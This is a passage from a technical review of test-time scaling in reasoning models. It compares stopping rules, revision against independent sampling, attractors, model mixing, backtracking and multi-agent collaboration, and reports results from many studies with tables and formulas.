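When Zeng and colleagues forced the same 32-billion-parameter distilled model to continue after finishing, it repaired fewer than 10% of its answers. Here it corrected 29% of its wrong answers at a confidence stop and 52% at a consistency stop. The comparison is rough because the benchmarks differ, but it suggests that reconsidering works much better while a model is still solving the problem than after it has reached a conclusion.

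Caldarella and colleagues tried consistency stopping on the image questions, ending each chain after two matching answers. This cut the average chain from 17.2 steps to 5.1, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 63.2% and the drift rate rose from 10.1% to 14.1%. A stopping rule can end a chain after the model has switched from the right answer to a wrong one and before it switches back.

Min and colleagues' own method, PUMA, checks whether the reasoning has stopped making progress. A small trained model compares each step with the one before it and flags steps that mostly repeat. PUMA prompts the reasoning model for a trial answer only after a step is flagged. It ends the reasoning if the model's confidence in that answer is above 0.98 and a second flagged step gives the same answer with nearly the same confidence. A fallback rule ends long chains that keep repeating without meeting those conditions.

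| Stopping rule | Accuracy, R1-Distill-7B | Tokens saved | Accuracy, Qwen3-30B | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0% | 0% | 81.7% | 0% |
| Trial answers agree | 35.1% | 82% | 23.2% | 91% |
| Confidence above a threshold | 57.9% | 22% | 81.3% | 22% |
| PUMA | 60.2% | 36% | 82.5% | 28% |

Across all five models, PUMA saved 26.2% of the tokens and kept accuracy roughly unchanged. I would treat the small gains in accuracy as noise. The averages give each benchmark equal weight, and the 7-billion-parameter model's improvement comes entirely from the two AIME sets, where one question changes the score by more than three points. On the three larger benchmarks, its accuracy was the same or slightly lower. So a good stopping rule saves tokens, but it recovers little of the 20 to 33 point gap that Caldarella and colleagues found between accuracy at the final answer and accuracy at the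 best stopping point.

Training might do better, since it can change what the model writes as well as when it stops. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a chain that ends in a wrong answer gets the same penalty on every token, including the part that found the right answer. Lee and colleagues' method, DASH, splits the chain at each intermediate answer, rewards the stretches that lead to a correct answer and penalises those that lead to a wrong one. On four mathematics benchmarks, the Nemotron model's average accuracy was 55.65% before any of this training, 58.13% after training without DASH, and 59.45% after the same training with DASH. But on AIME 2025, the benchmark on which Lee and colleagues found the most drift, the DASH version with the best average scored 47.5%, compared with 50.3% for the same training without DASH.

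## Why do revisions find fewer new correct answers than independent attempts?

A revision starts from a prompt that already contains an answer, and the new answer tends to resemble it, so revisions explore fewer answers and approaches than independent attempts do. This seems to be the main reason coverage grew more slowly with revisions in Zeng and colleagues' experiment, even when both methods used the same number of tokens. The lack of a good selector and the length of the prompt explain much less of the difference.

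### More information, less coverage

In theory, revision should never do worse. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning*, compare two classes of policy, meaning rules for producing $k$ answers. In a parallel policy each answer depends only on the question, while in a sequential policy it may also depend on earlier answers. Every parallel policy is also a sequential one that ignores the history, so

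$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi_{\text{seq}}} \mathbb{E}[\text{Succ@}k] \;\ge\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi_{\text{par}}} \mathbb{E}[\text{Succ@}k],$$

where the expected value of Succ@$k$ is coverage after $k$ answers. The best sequential policy can also do better, by avoiding answers that have already failed. Take the earlier invented problem on which a model is right 20% of the time and makes one popular mistake 35% of the time. A model that knew the popular mistake was wrong, and never repeated it, would be right on 20/65, or 31%, of its next attempts.

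The inequality compares the best policies of each kind, and a real model may be far from the best. Suppose that in each revision a model repeats its previous answer with probability $c$, and otherwise makes a fresh attempt that succeeds with probability $p$. Its coverage after $N$ answers is

$$1-(1-p)\bigl[1-(1-c)\,p\bigr]^{N-1}.$$

If each new answer is correct with probability $p = 0.2$ and the model doesn't repeat earlier answers, eight answers give 83% coverage, the same as eight independent attempts. If each revision has a 70% chance of repeating the previous answer, coverage is 48%.

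### Three explanations for the gap

Gu and colleagues tested models from the Qwen3, distilled R1 and Gemini 2.5 families on the 30 questions of AIME 2025 and 167 programming problems from LiveCodeBench to find out why parallel sampling outperforms sequential sampling. With equal numbers of answers, parallel sampling was more accurate on both benchmarks.

Only parallel sampling uses a vote or test to select the final answer, but this doesn't explain its advantage on mathematics questions. Gu and colleagues took a majority vote over the sequential answers too. This smoothed the accuracy curve but didn't raise it, and sometimes lowered accuracy when there were only a few answers. They also tried a perfect verifier, which makes accuracy equal to coverage. The gap on the mathematics questions remained or grew, so the sequential runs must have reached correct answers on fewer problems.

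On the programming problems, a selector helped somewhat. Some sequential runs began with a correct program and then revised it into a wrong one, and selecting with public and generated tests recovered some of the correct programs. That narrowed the gap with parallel sampling, especially for the distilled models. Selecting with the hidden tests that decide correctness widened parallel sampling's lead.

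An experiment by Gu and colleagues doesn't support the second explanation, that long prompts make models worse. To separate the length of a prompt from its content, they put unrelated code files in front of each programming problem and had Gemini 2.5 Flash make eight independent attempts. Single-attempt accuracy was 62.2% with no added text and 63.2% with 32,000 added tokens. At least one of the eight attempts was correct on 77.8% of problems in both cases. At the lengths in between, this share varied from 74.9% to 79.6%, or 125 to 133 problems, with no trend. Length also can't explain why the Markov version trailed parallel sampling, because the single solution in its prompt usually adds only one or two thousand tokens.

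The remaining explanation is that revisions explore less. Gu and colleagues measured this with embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. They computed the cosine similarity between the lists for pairs of solutions to the same problem. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction. The table gives the average similarities from one of the two embedding models they used.

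| Task and model | Independent attempts | Revisions that see the latest solution | Revisions that see all solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.877 | 0.963 | 0.966 |
| Programming, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.839 | 0.902 | 0.904 |
| Mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.916 | 0.946 | 0.945 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-14B | 0.921 | 0.950 | 0.962 |

Revisions were more alike than independent attempts for every model tested, with both embedding models. All the similarity values are high because the solutions address the same question.

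One AIME question asks how many ordered triples $(a, b, c)$ of positive integers up to $3^6$ make $a^3+b^3+c^3$ a multiple of $3^7$, with the answer given modulo 1,000. The correct answer is 735. In its seventh solution, Qwen3-14B assumed that sums of three cubes are spread evenly over all possible remainders modulo $3^7$. It divided the $3^{18}$ triples by $3^7$, got $3^{11} = 177{,}147$, and answered 147. The assumption is false because a sum of three cubes never leaves a remainder of 4 or 5 when divided by 9. The eighth solution repeated the assumption in nearly the same words and also answered 147. Models can also repeat themselves after seeing error messages. On one programming problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept failing the same public test, and its fifth, seventh and eighth programs were identical.

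In another experiment, Gu and colleagues drew several independent answers from a prompt that contained all the previous solutions from a sequential run. Accuracy on a single draw was higher with more solutions in the prompt, but the original prompt without any solutions did better when they drew several answers and used a perfect selector, which always picks a correct answer if there is one. The earlier solutions made each answer a little more likely to be correct, but they also made the answers more alike, so extra draws added less coverage.

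The experiments don't show how much of the gap comes from the shorter reasoning in revisions, because none of them forced revisions to be as long as first attempts. A model that uses fewer tokens on a hard problem might solve it less often even if it never copied anything. But shorter reasoning can't explain the whole gap, because Zeng and colleagues found a similar one at equal token counts.

### Where the repetition comes from

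Language models are good at continuing patterns in their prompt, partly because of induction heads, components that look back to earlier occurrences of the current text and raise the probability of whatever came next. Gu and colleagues plotted which earlier tokens Qwen3-14B attended to while writing its seventh solution, and found the diagonal stripes typical of induction heads running through the previous solutions. The stripes appeared whether those solutions were all correct, all wrong or mixed. This fits the explanation that revisions copy earlier solutions but doesn't prove it, because nobody disabled the heads to see whether the answers became more varied.

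Training can strengthen a model's tendency to repeat its earlier answers. Liu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards a single answer per question, and asked it to try again after each wrong answer. On about 70% of the questions it got wrong five times in a row, it gave the same answer all five times. In other models, the share of distinct answers also fell after such training, from 78.0% to 65.7% for a 32-billion-parameter model and from 38.0% to 15.4% for a 1.5-billion-parameter one, each trained with a different method. Reinforcement learning concentrates a model's probability on fewer answers, so independent attempts repeat each other too. It can therefore explain only part of the difference between sequential and parallel scaling. When Liu and colleagues included retries in the training, success over several turns improved by up to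 14%.

The same problem can arise before a model has finished its first answer. *ParaThinker* (2025) reports a test in which a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled R1 model had to continue from the first 0 to 1,600 tokens of one of its own failed solutions to AIME 2024 problems. Final accuracy fell as the flawed opening got longer, even though the model had plenty of tokens left to change course.

Where in a solution the model looks for its mistake also matters. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (Wolf, Wies and Shashua, 2026) treats a solution as a path through a tree, with a choice of next steps at each point. A model that learns only that a complete path failed can rule out just that path, but if it learns that the second step was wrong, it can rule out every path through that step. In the paper's model of this process, reflection that finds the earliest wrong step often enough reduces the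 number of attempts needed from exponential to polynomial in the length of the solution.

Wolf and colleagues prove that if reflection catches mistakes only in the second half of a solution, the first step's chance of being right stays at its initial value for the first $2^{n/2}$ attempts, where $n$ is the number of steps. For a 40-step solution, that is about a million attempts. The theory assumes that the model lowers the probability of a step after identifying it as wrong, but the model that repeated 147 hadn't identified the faulty step. In this theory, praising a step is riskier than criticizing one, because raising the probability of a wrong step always lowers the chance of a correct solution.

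### Telling the model that it was wrong

If repetition is the problem, telling a model that its answer failed, and why, should help. In their sequential runs, Gu and colleagues gave the model errors from both the public and hidden tests, so it always saw evidence when its program was wrong. Revision then caught up with parallel sampling for Gemini 2.5 Flash and the 14-billion-parameter distilled model, but not for the 7-billion-parameter one. On hard problems, parallel sampling was still as good or better.

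*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, giving each method five attempts per task. Without test results, parallel sampling, with the model choosing its own best attempt, solved 72.3% of the tasks on average, and revision solved 69.3%. When each revision could see whether the previous attempt had passed the tests, revision reached 87.1% coverage and parallel sampling 82.0%. All three models did better with parallel sampling in the first comparison and with revision in the second. But the first comparison measures final accuracy, so it includes the model's errors in choosing, and the second depends on the benchmark's own tests.

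Telling a model that its answer is wrong helps, even without an explanation of the error. In *ReAPO* (Dao, Morton-Ferguson and colleagues, 2026), a model whose answer fails a check is told that the answer is wrong and that it should try something else. Even before any training on retries, a small model needed substantially fewer attempts to reach a given coverage this way than with independent sampling. In an ordinary revision, the model isn't told whether its previous answer was correct.

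Models can also vary their answers without feedback if the prompt asks for variety. In *The Road Less Traveled*, Kang and Zhang (2025) had DeepSeek-V3.1 generate 500 answers naming places in China in a fixed format. The answers contained 11 distinct places when each call produced one place, 22 when each call listed five different places, and 80 when each call listed ten. Seeing the earlier answers increased exploration because the task was to avoid them. Naming a new place is much easier than finding a new proof. For real problems, Kang and Zhang have the model list short sketches of different methods in sequence, then write out each full solution separately.

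### Attractors

Rance and colleagues describe the repetition as a property of the whole process. They call a set of answers an attractor if a run that enters the set is unlikely to leave it. More precisely, let $S_t$ be the state of a run at step $t$, which for self-refine is the latest answer and for recursive self-aggregation is the current pool of twelve. Given two small thresholds $\epsilon_0$ and $\epsilon_1$, a non-empty set of states $A$ is an attractor if it meets three conditions:

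1. From any state $s$ in $A$, the chance of leaving at the next step is small: $\sum_{s' \notin A} P(S_{t+1}=s' \mid S_t=s) < \epsilon_0$.
2. There is a larger set $B$ around $A$ from which runs tend to end up in $A$: for every $s$ in $B$ and some $k>0$, $P(S_{t+k}\in A \mid S_t=s) > 1-\epsilon_1$.
3. No smaller set inside $A$ is itself an attractor.

Two answers with different wording can make the same argument, so Rance and colleagues first grouped answers by meaning. A small model summarised each answer in four sentences, an embedding model turned the summary into 256 numbers, and a clustering algorithm sorted the results into groups of about a dozen answers. Three self-refine runs of 60 answers each on one problem gave 15 clusters. They counted how often an answer in one cluster led to an answer in another, which gave a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the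 current one. They then searched for sets of clusters that met the definition of an attractor, with both thresholds at 0.1. To check the result, they generated a new next state from each of 100 states inside attractors for each combination of method, model and benchmark. Between 92% and 100% of the new states stayed in the same attractor.

One example is an olympiad problem about a convex polygon with 1,001 sides. It asks for the smallest $n$ such that the total length of any $n$ diagonals is at least that of the remaining ones. One self-refine run started with the correct answer, 499,000, and kept returning to it. Another run made an elementary error in each of its first three answers. From the fourth answer on, it repeated a long, false argument that a regular polygon must be the worst case. Both runs were in attractors, but this harmed only the second.

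They tested 27 combinations: three scaling methods, three models (GPT OSS 120B, Gemma 3 12B and Granite 4.1 8B) and three benchmarks, two of olympiad-style mathematics and one of reasoning games. On average, 53.8% of runs had entered an attractor within the first four states. The table gives the averages by method. (Reasoning cache repeatedly summarises its work and answers again from the summary. The last column is for a remedy, random switching between models.)

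| Method | All three models | GPT OSS 120B alone | Random mixture of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning cache | 44% | 38% | 18% |
| Self-refine | 45% | 41% | 21% |
| Recursive self-aggregation | 73% | 81% | 56% |

The figure for recursive self-aggregation is higher partly because the method makes more attempts. Each of its states has twelve answers, so a run has made 48 attempts by the fourth state, compared with four for self-refine.

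Coverage nearly stopped rising once a run entered an attractor. Many runs enter one by reaching the correct answer, so this plateau alone doesn't show that attractors block progress. To estimate the harm, Rance and colleagues compared pairs of runs on the same problem that both ended in attractors. In 15.4% of pairs, one attractor contained only wrong answers while the other contained the correct one, which showed that the model could reach it. At least 7.7% of attractors were therefore harmful. Since 74.7% of runs ended in an attractor, escaping the harmful ones could raise accuracy by at least 5.8 points.

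A similar pattern appears outside mathematics and games. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) reports that when a model repeatedly revises a text, it soon settles into a range of versions it prefers, and further revisions change little. This may be harmless when the text only needs polishing.

### Switching models to escape

A wrong argument that traps one model may not trap another. Rance and colleagues therefore replaced the single model with a mixture that picks one of the three models at random for every call, keeping the total number of calls the same. The share of runs that entered an attractor within four states fell by 21.2 percentage points on average compared with GPT OSS 120B alone.

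The next table gives coverage over 60 answers. The sequential figures average the three scaling methods.

| Benchmark | Parallel, GPT OSS 120B | Sequential, GPT OSS 120B | Parallel, mixture | Sequential, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-AnswerBench (400 problems) | 82.8% | 81.9% | 82.0% | 85.9% |
| AMO-Bench-P (39 problems) | 64.5% | 64.4% | 62.8% | 66.6% |
| Reasoning Gym Games (100 problems) | 79.0% | 78.9% | 77.3% | 79.3% |

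With GPT OSS 120B alone, sequential scaling covered about as many problems as parallel scaling, so the coverage deficit in the earlier experiments isn't universal. When both methods used a mixture of three models, sequential scaling led by 3.3 points on average. The mixture's sequential lead over 60 independent attempts by GPT OSS 120B, the strongest of the three, was about 1.9 points, mostly from the two mathematics benchmarks.

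Adding the weaker models to parallel sampling lowered coverage, so the gain doesn't come from those models solving problems by themselves. In an example that Rance and colleagues picked by hand, GPT OSS 120B kept returning 17,424 for a problem whose answer is 69,169. Its derivation was right except that it failed to exclude some even candidates. The wrong answer is the square of 132, and the correct one is the square of 263, the 132nd odd number. Gemma usually answered 132, which was further off, but it approached the problem differently. Given both solutions in one prompt, GPT OSS 120B identified the conflict and answered 263, and in the next round it reached 69,169.

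Raising the temperature to add variety didn't meaningfully improve coverage, and rephrasing the question before every call left it the same or lower in most of the tests. Mixing models helped least when they came from the same family or had similar abilities.

### Finding correct answers and keeping them

A mixture that is more likely to change wrong answers can also be more likely to change correct ones. In the earlier formula for revision, suppose a model starts at 60% accuracy and, in each round, corrects 5% of its wrong answers and loses 1% of its correct ones. After ten rounds, coverage is 76% and the accuracy of the current answer is 71%. If a mixture instead corrects 8% and loses 4%, coverage is 83% but accuracy is only 65%.

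Rance and colleagues found this trade-off when they varied how often the mixture used its strongest model. They set the probabilities of the three models to

$$\frac{1+2c}{3}, \quad \frac{1-c}{3}, \quad \frac{1-c}{3},$$

so that $c = 0$ uses all three equally and $c = 1$ uses only GPT OSS 120B. In recursive self-aggregation, coverage was highest at $c = 0.75$, where GPT OSS 120B writes five answers in six. Final accuracy was highest at $c = 1$. The single strong model was best at producing a correct answer when the previous state already contained one, and that mattered more for the answer the system returned than the extra problems the mixture had solved along the way.

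The two goals need not conflict if the system pursues them at different times. Rance and colleagues started recursive self-aggregation at $c = 0.75$ and raised $c$ steadily to 1 by the last answer, so that early rounds explored and later rounds preserved earlier findings. Compared with GPT OSS 120B alone, final accuracy rose by 2.2 points on IMO-AnswerBench (about nine of 400 problems) and 2.3 points on the reasoning games (about two of 100). Cost fell by about 3.5% because some calls went to cheaper models.

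Rance and colleagues tested only open models, none of them at the frontier, and mixing models may help little when the models are already strong. When they mixed Qwen 3.5 122B with GPT OSS 120B on IMO-AnswerBench, the baselines already solved 395 and 389 of the 400 problems, and mixing lowered the result. Mixing did help a larger pair, Qwen3 235B and GPT OSS 120B, on the harder AMO-Bench-P, where it kept solving new problems after the single-model run had levelled off.

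Mixing models lowered coverage by 5 to 9 points on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new case. Mixing gave some of the strongest model's calls to weaker models, and there were few attractors to escape. With GPT OSS 120B alone, only 8% to 26% of runs entered an attractor within four states, depending on the method. Rance and colleagues suggest that mathematics problems and games state a goal that a model can check its answer against, so a faulty check can lead it to treat a wrong answer as final, whereas an ARC puzzle doesn't state its rule. They didn't test this explanation.

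## When does sequential scaling reach answers that parallel sampling does not?

Sequential scaling reaches answers that parallel sampling misses when each step of a problem depends on the one before and a short attempt ends before the model can work through them all. The model then has to guess the remaining steps, and sampling more short attempts only gives it more guesses.

### A path with ten forks

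A path has ten forks, each with two branches. The correct branch leads to the next fork in one step, and the wrong one is a dead end after two. A walker who can turn back loses four steps on every wrong branch, two in and two out. If the walker picks the wrong branch first half the time, the walk takes 30 steps on average and at most 50.

A walker who can't turn back has to guess all ten forks correctly, which has a chance of $1/2^{10}$, or one in 1,024. With 100 such walkers, at least one succeeds only 9% of the time. Failed walks last about three steps, but one success still takes roughly 3,000 steps on average, a hundred times as many as the walker who turns back needs.

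Turning back helps this much only because the wrong branches soon end. If the walker couldn't tell a wrong route from the right one until the last step, as with a combination lock, turning back would only prevent repeats, and the walker would try about 512 routes on average instead of 1,024. Turning back also helps less when the walker guesses well. A walker who picks the right branch 90% of the time gets through 35% of the time without ever turning back, and if five such walkers try independently, at least one gets through 88% of the time.

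### Graphs that defeat short attempts

Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this result for language models in *Let Me Think!*. Their task uses a graph (a set of points joined by lines) made of two separate, identical pieces. The model reads a shuffled list of the lines and must say which of two points, $t_1$ or $t_2$, is connected to a starting point $s$. A random guess is right half the time.

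One theorem shows that a transformer can solve a graph task with a single chain of thought whose length grows polynomially with the size of the graph. On large graphs, a majority vote over any polynomial number of constant-length chains does no better than guessing. The proof treats each short chain as a shallow circuit, so a vote over many of them is also a shallow circuit. The theorem assumes that circuits of this kind can't solve every problem that a computer with very little working memory can solve.

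To work out how long a chain must be, Mirtaheri and colleagues assume that a model can look up the neighbours of only one point at a time, and that each lookup takes tokens. Suppose the graph is two separate paths of length $L$. Then $L-1$ lookups are always enough to find the correct answer, but with $(L-2)/2$ or fewer the chance of a correct answer is exactly one half. A vote over a million such attempts would still have a one-half chance of being correct, while coverage would be close to 100% through guessing alone.

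Their "bridge" graphs are closer to the forked path. Each has $d$ intersections, with a route of length $l$ and another of length $2l$ between neighbouring ones. The model can look only at points next to those it has already reached. For any $\delta$ between 0 and 1, some method that makes $(1+\delta)\,2ld$ lookups succeeds with probability at least $1-e^{-d\delta^2/2}$, while any method limited to $(1-\delta)\tfrac{3}{2}ld$ lookups succeeds with probability at most

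$$\tfrac12 + e^{-3d\delta^2/4}.$$

With 400 intersections, $l = 10$ and $\delta = 0.2$, a chain of 9,600 lookups succeeds more than 99.9% of the time. A chain of 4,800 lookups, which is still longer than the shortest route, improves on the success rate of guessing by at most six in a million. A majority vote would need roughly a billion of these shorter chains to be right two-thirds of the time.

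Mirtaheri and colleagues acknowledge that the lookup rule is an idealisation without direct theoretical backing, so they also trained small models on bridge graphs with dead ends. One model learned from depth-first search, which follows a route until it fails and then returns to the last choice. On graphs with five intersections, this model found a valid route every time, while a model trained only on shortest routes never found one. Random guessing would do about as well as the second model. A random walker has three unexplored routes at the start and four at each later intersection, so it finds the shortest route on average once in $3 \times 4^4 = 768$ tries.

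For the parallel runs, Mirtaheri and colleagues used a selector that checks each route, so a poor vote can't explain the results. At equal total tokens, the search-trained model still did better with one longer chain than with several shorter ones. Three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models showed a similar pattern. They needed roughly a thousand tokens to do better than guessing, partly because they spent many tokens describing their plan, and voting over shorter chains gained almost nothing. Once the chains were long enough, voting started to help, and the researchers conclude that extra attempts can then become the better use of compute.

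Training can also lengthen the chains. A model that had learned to write out a route without backtracking proved its answer on 21% of graphs with three intersections. After four rounds of training on its own verified chains, it proved its answer on 92%, and its chains were longer.

### Two puzzles with opposite results

Many problems require a search but don't benefit from a long one. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) compared sequential and parallel scaling on CountDown and Sudoku. In CountDown, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 96, 11, 78 and 22 can make 16, since 96 − 78 = 18, 22 / 11 = 2, and 18 − 2 = 16.

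One study trained two small models from scratch for each of two puzzles, CountDown and Sudoku. The backtracking model learned from full records of a depth-first search, including wrong turns, and searched within one chain. The direct model learned only from correct solutions and made many independent attempts, succeeding if any was correct. Solutions to both puzzles are trivial to check, so coverage and final accuracy are the same. At equal computation, the direct model did better on CountDown at every budget, and the backtracking model did better on Sudoku.

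CountDown has 1,152 possible search paths, about as many as the forked path has routes, yet independent attempts did better. The direct model needed fewer than ten attempts for most of the puzzles it solved, so it wasn't guessing blindly. A CountDown solution is also only three operations long, so starting again takes little computation. The hard Sudoku boards, by contrast, started with about 20 of 81 cells filled in, which left a long series of choices that depend on one another.

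Qin and colleagues tested whether depth was the cause by changing it. They made CountDown deeper by joining two puzzles, so the player had to reach an intermediate number first. The direct model's lead shrank, and at some budgets the backtracking model overtook it. They made Sudoku shallower by filling in ten more cells. The backtracking model's lead shrank for the models with 38 million parameters, but the result was unclear for those with 17 million.

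The quality of the training examples also mattered. The search that produced them solved only 57% of the CountDown puzzles but 98% of the Sudoku boards. On CountDown, the backtracking model copied the search's inefficiencies, and making the model larger didn't help. Reinforcement learning let it depart from the examples, and it then solved nearly 70% of the puzzles, more than the search had. Reinforcement learning also raised the direct model's single-attempt accuracy to over 40%, but made its attempts so alike that extra ones hardly helped.

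### Two studies that disagree

Experiments on ordinary benchmarks have reached opposite conclusions. *Scaling over Scaling* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, May 2025) reports that parallel scaling consistently outperforms sequential scaling, while *The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, November 2025) reports that sequential scaling outperforms parallel scaling in 95.6% of configurations. Their set-ups differ in several ways.

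| | *The Sequential Edge* | *Scaling over Scaling* |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-OSS (20B, 120B), Qwen3 Instruct (30B, 235B), Kimi-K2 Instruct | R1-Distill (1.5B, 7B) |
| Token limit per attempt | 4,096 | 32,000 |
| Attempts or rounds | 3, 6 or 9 | 4, 8 or 32 |
| Answer from a sequential run | Vote over all rounds | Last answer |
| Benchmarks | AIME 2024 and 2025, GPQA | The same, plus MATH-500 |
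| Comparisons won | Sequential 43 of 45 | Parallel 21 of 24 |

The most likely explanation is the 4,096-token limit, which is tight for a competition problem. Sharma and Chopra's prompt for the next round begins "Wait, continue your analysis", so a second round can finish work that the limit cut short, while another independent attempt starts over and may run out of tokens at the same point. Six rounds then resemble one chain of up to 24,576 tokens. Consistent with this explanation, sequential scaling led by an average of about 19 points on the two AIME sets, where solutions tend to be long, and by 4.5 points on GPQA. The largest lead was for Qwen3-235B on AIME 2025, with 76.7% after six rounds against 30.0% for six independent attempts.

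With 32,000 tokens, an attempt usually has room to finish, so the next round starts from a completed answer. Gu and colleagues found that the model tends to repeat that answer. This explanation is an inference, since the models differ too. Running the same models under both limits would test it directly.

The selector doesn't explain the disagreement. *Scaling over Scaling* puts its sequential runs at a disadvantage by returning the last answer, but parallel scaling also led in coverage, which needs no selector, in 21 of 24 comparisons. On AIME 2024, the 1.5-billion-parameter model covered 80% of problems with 32 parallel attempts and 70% with 32 sequential rounds. Returning the last answer lowered the sequential runs' accuracy, which was 30%, the same as for a single attempt. Sequential scaling's large lead with Qwen3-235B on AIME 2024 also remains when both methods use a plain majority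 vote, at 76.7% to 36.7%.

The number of rounds doesn't explain the difference either, because the ranges overlap and parallel scaling was already ahead in most comparisons at four and eight attempts. Chance can account for some of the closer results, because each AIME set has only 30 questions. Some of Sharma and Chopra's numbers also conflict. For GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2024 with six rounds, sequential scaling scores 66.7% in one set of results but no more than 56.7% in another, under any of seven voting rules. Parallel scaling scores 56.7%, so the sequential lead may not exist. Sequential scaling's larger leads with the Qwen3 models don't have this problem.

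### Voting by confidence

Sharma and Chopra combine the rounds with inverse-entropy voting, which gives more weight to chains in which the model was surer of each next token. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Let $q_{tk}$ be the probability of the $k$-th likeliest candidate for token $t$. Counting only the top five candidates, the entropy $h_t$ at that token and the weight $w$ of a chain of $n$ tokens are

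$$h_t = \sum_{k=1}^{5} q_{tk}\log_2\frac{1}{q_{tk}}, \qquad w = \frac{n}{h_1 + h_2 + \dots + h_n},$$

so the weight of a chain's vote is one divided by its average entropy. Suppose two rounds on the earlier sum of multiples of 3 or 5 return 683 with an entropy of 0.8 each, and a third returns 593 with an entropy of 0.3. The answer 683 gets 1.25 + 1.25 = 2.5 and 593 gets 3.3, so the lone correct answer wins.

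This vote had the best or joint-best score in 29 of 30 sequential configurations, compared with 13 for a plain majority vote, but it was only about two points more accurate on average. That is far too little to explain sequential scaling's lead over parallel scaling. Althoubi's tests of confidence weighting on independent answers also found no significant gain. Rules that gave more weight to later rounds generally beat those that favoured earlier ones, as one would expect if the early rounds were often unfinished.

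### One long run or ten short ones

Another way to test the value of length is to compare one long run with several shorter runs that use the same total number of tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) does this on five benchmarks, using ten runs that are each a tenth as long as the single run. Averaged over the models, the ten runs scored higher on every benchmark, by 2.8 points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and by 28.3 points on HealthBench. However, the score for the ten runs is coverage, not final accuracy.

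Newer models generally gained less from splitting one long run into several short ones. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all scored lower with ten short runs than with one long run, even when a perfect selector chose among the short runs' answers. The long runs must therefore have solved problems that none of the ten short runs did.

Training a model to revise can also make sequential scaling outperform parallel sampling. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to solve competitive programming problems and to check and refine its solutions. Refinement beat parallel generation at every token budget, scoring about 0.49 against 0.45 at 160,000 tokens. Refining several solutions in parallel did best and kept improving after refinement alone had levelled off.

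### Counting time instead of tokens

All these comparisons count tokens or arithmetic, and the better method can change when time is limited instead. In *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the 32-billion-parameter model s1.1 on MATH-500 and compared single chains of 1,024 to 8,192 tokens with a majority vote over chains of a fixed length. For the same number of tokens, the longer chains were more accurate. But voting reached the same accuracy up to 1.6 times as fast, because its chains ran simultaneously.

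Longer chains also take more computation per token. In Qin and colleagues' formula, the computation for attending to earlier tokens grows with the square of the chain's length, so one chain of 4,096 tokens needs about eight times as much of this computation as eight chains of 512 tokens combined. Their comparison includes this extra computation, and backtracking still did better than parallel sampling on Sudoku.

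Neither measure helps short attempts on a problem like the two-path graph, where a chain below a certain length does no better than random guessing. On such problems, a reliable answer takes at least as long as writing one sufficiently long chain, however many machines are available.

### How far can a chain usefully grow?

A long chain helps only if the model can use the extra length. Tillman uses the term compute extrapolation for continued improvement in performance when a model spends more computation per task than it did in training. He defines the training amount, $N$, so that 99% of the training compute went to tasks that used no more than $N$ each, which prevents one unusually long task from setting the limit.

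Tillman proposes two measurements. The ceiling is the multiple of $N$ at which performance stops rising. The slope is the actual gain divided by the gain that the curve below $N$ would predict. For example, if the model scores 60% at $N$ and the curve predicts 80% at ten times $N$, but the model scores 70% there, the slope is 0.5. Tillman expects both to improve as developers get better at managing long contexts and at running several agents together. Outsiders can rarely measure either, because developers don't publish how much compute their training tasks used.

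### Agents that share what they find

Agents that work for hours with tools can combine parallel and sequential scaling, since several can work at once and still build on one another's results. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis et al., 2026) compared a team of $k$ agents that share a log with the best of $k$ separate agents. The team had no assigned roles and no manager. Each agent was told to start with a different approach and to adopt another agent's only after seeing a clearly better result.

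Park and colleagues explain the possible benefit with a task of $m$ stages. If agent $i$ needs time $X_{ij}$ for stage $j$, then

$$T_{\text{best}} = \min_i \sum_{j=1}^m X_{ij}, \qquad T_{\text{team}} = \sum_{j=1}^m \min_i X_{ij}.$$

Suppose one agent needs one hour for the first stage and five for the second, while another needs four for the first and two for the second. Working separately, each takes six hours. If the first agent shares its result after an hour, the second can finish two hours later, for a total of three. The formula assumes that sharing takes no time and that agents keep searching independently after each breakthrough.

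The main test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 unfamiliar games in which agents must work out the rules by playing. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, teams of five solved 8.0% of games on average, while the best of five separate agents solved 2.2%. Matching the team took 33 separate agents and 4.9 times as many tokens. Most of the gain came from a few games. On LP85, 65% of the teams succeeded, but none of 64 separate agents did. A single agent with five times the usual budget of actions never got past 10% on that game, so running one agent for longer did not match the teams. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra now succeed easily on the benchmark.

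Sharing also helped on two optimisation tasks. In the first, agents wrote a program to pack irregular pieces into a small rectangle. The best of 20 three-agent teams scored 0.945, compared with 0.883 for the best of 60 separate agents given the same three hours. On the winning team, one agent proposed placing each piece where it touched the most others, but its program was too slow. A second agent wrote a fast version working only from the first agent's message, and a third extended it to count contact with the walls. In the second task, four GPT-5.6 Sol agents spent 96 hours shrinking a program that recognises handwritten digits. The team got it down to 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best of four separate agents and 2,461 for the best human solution.

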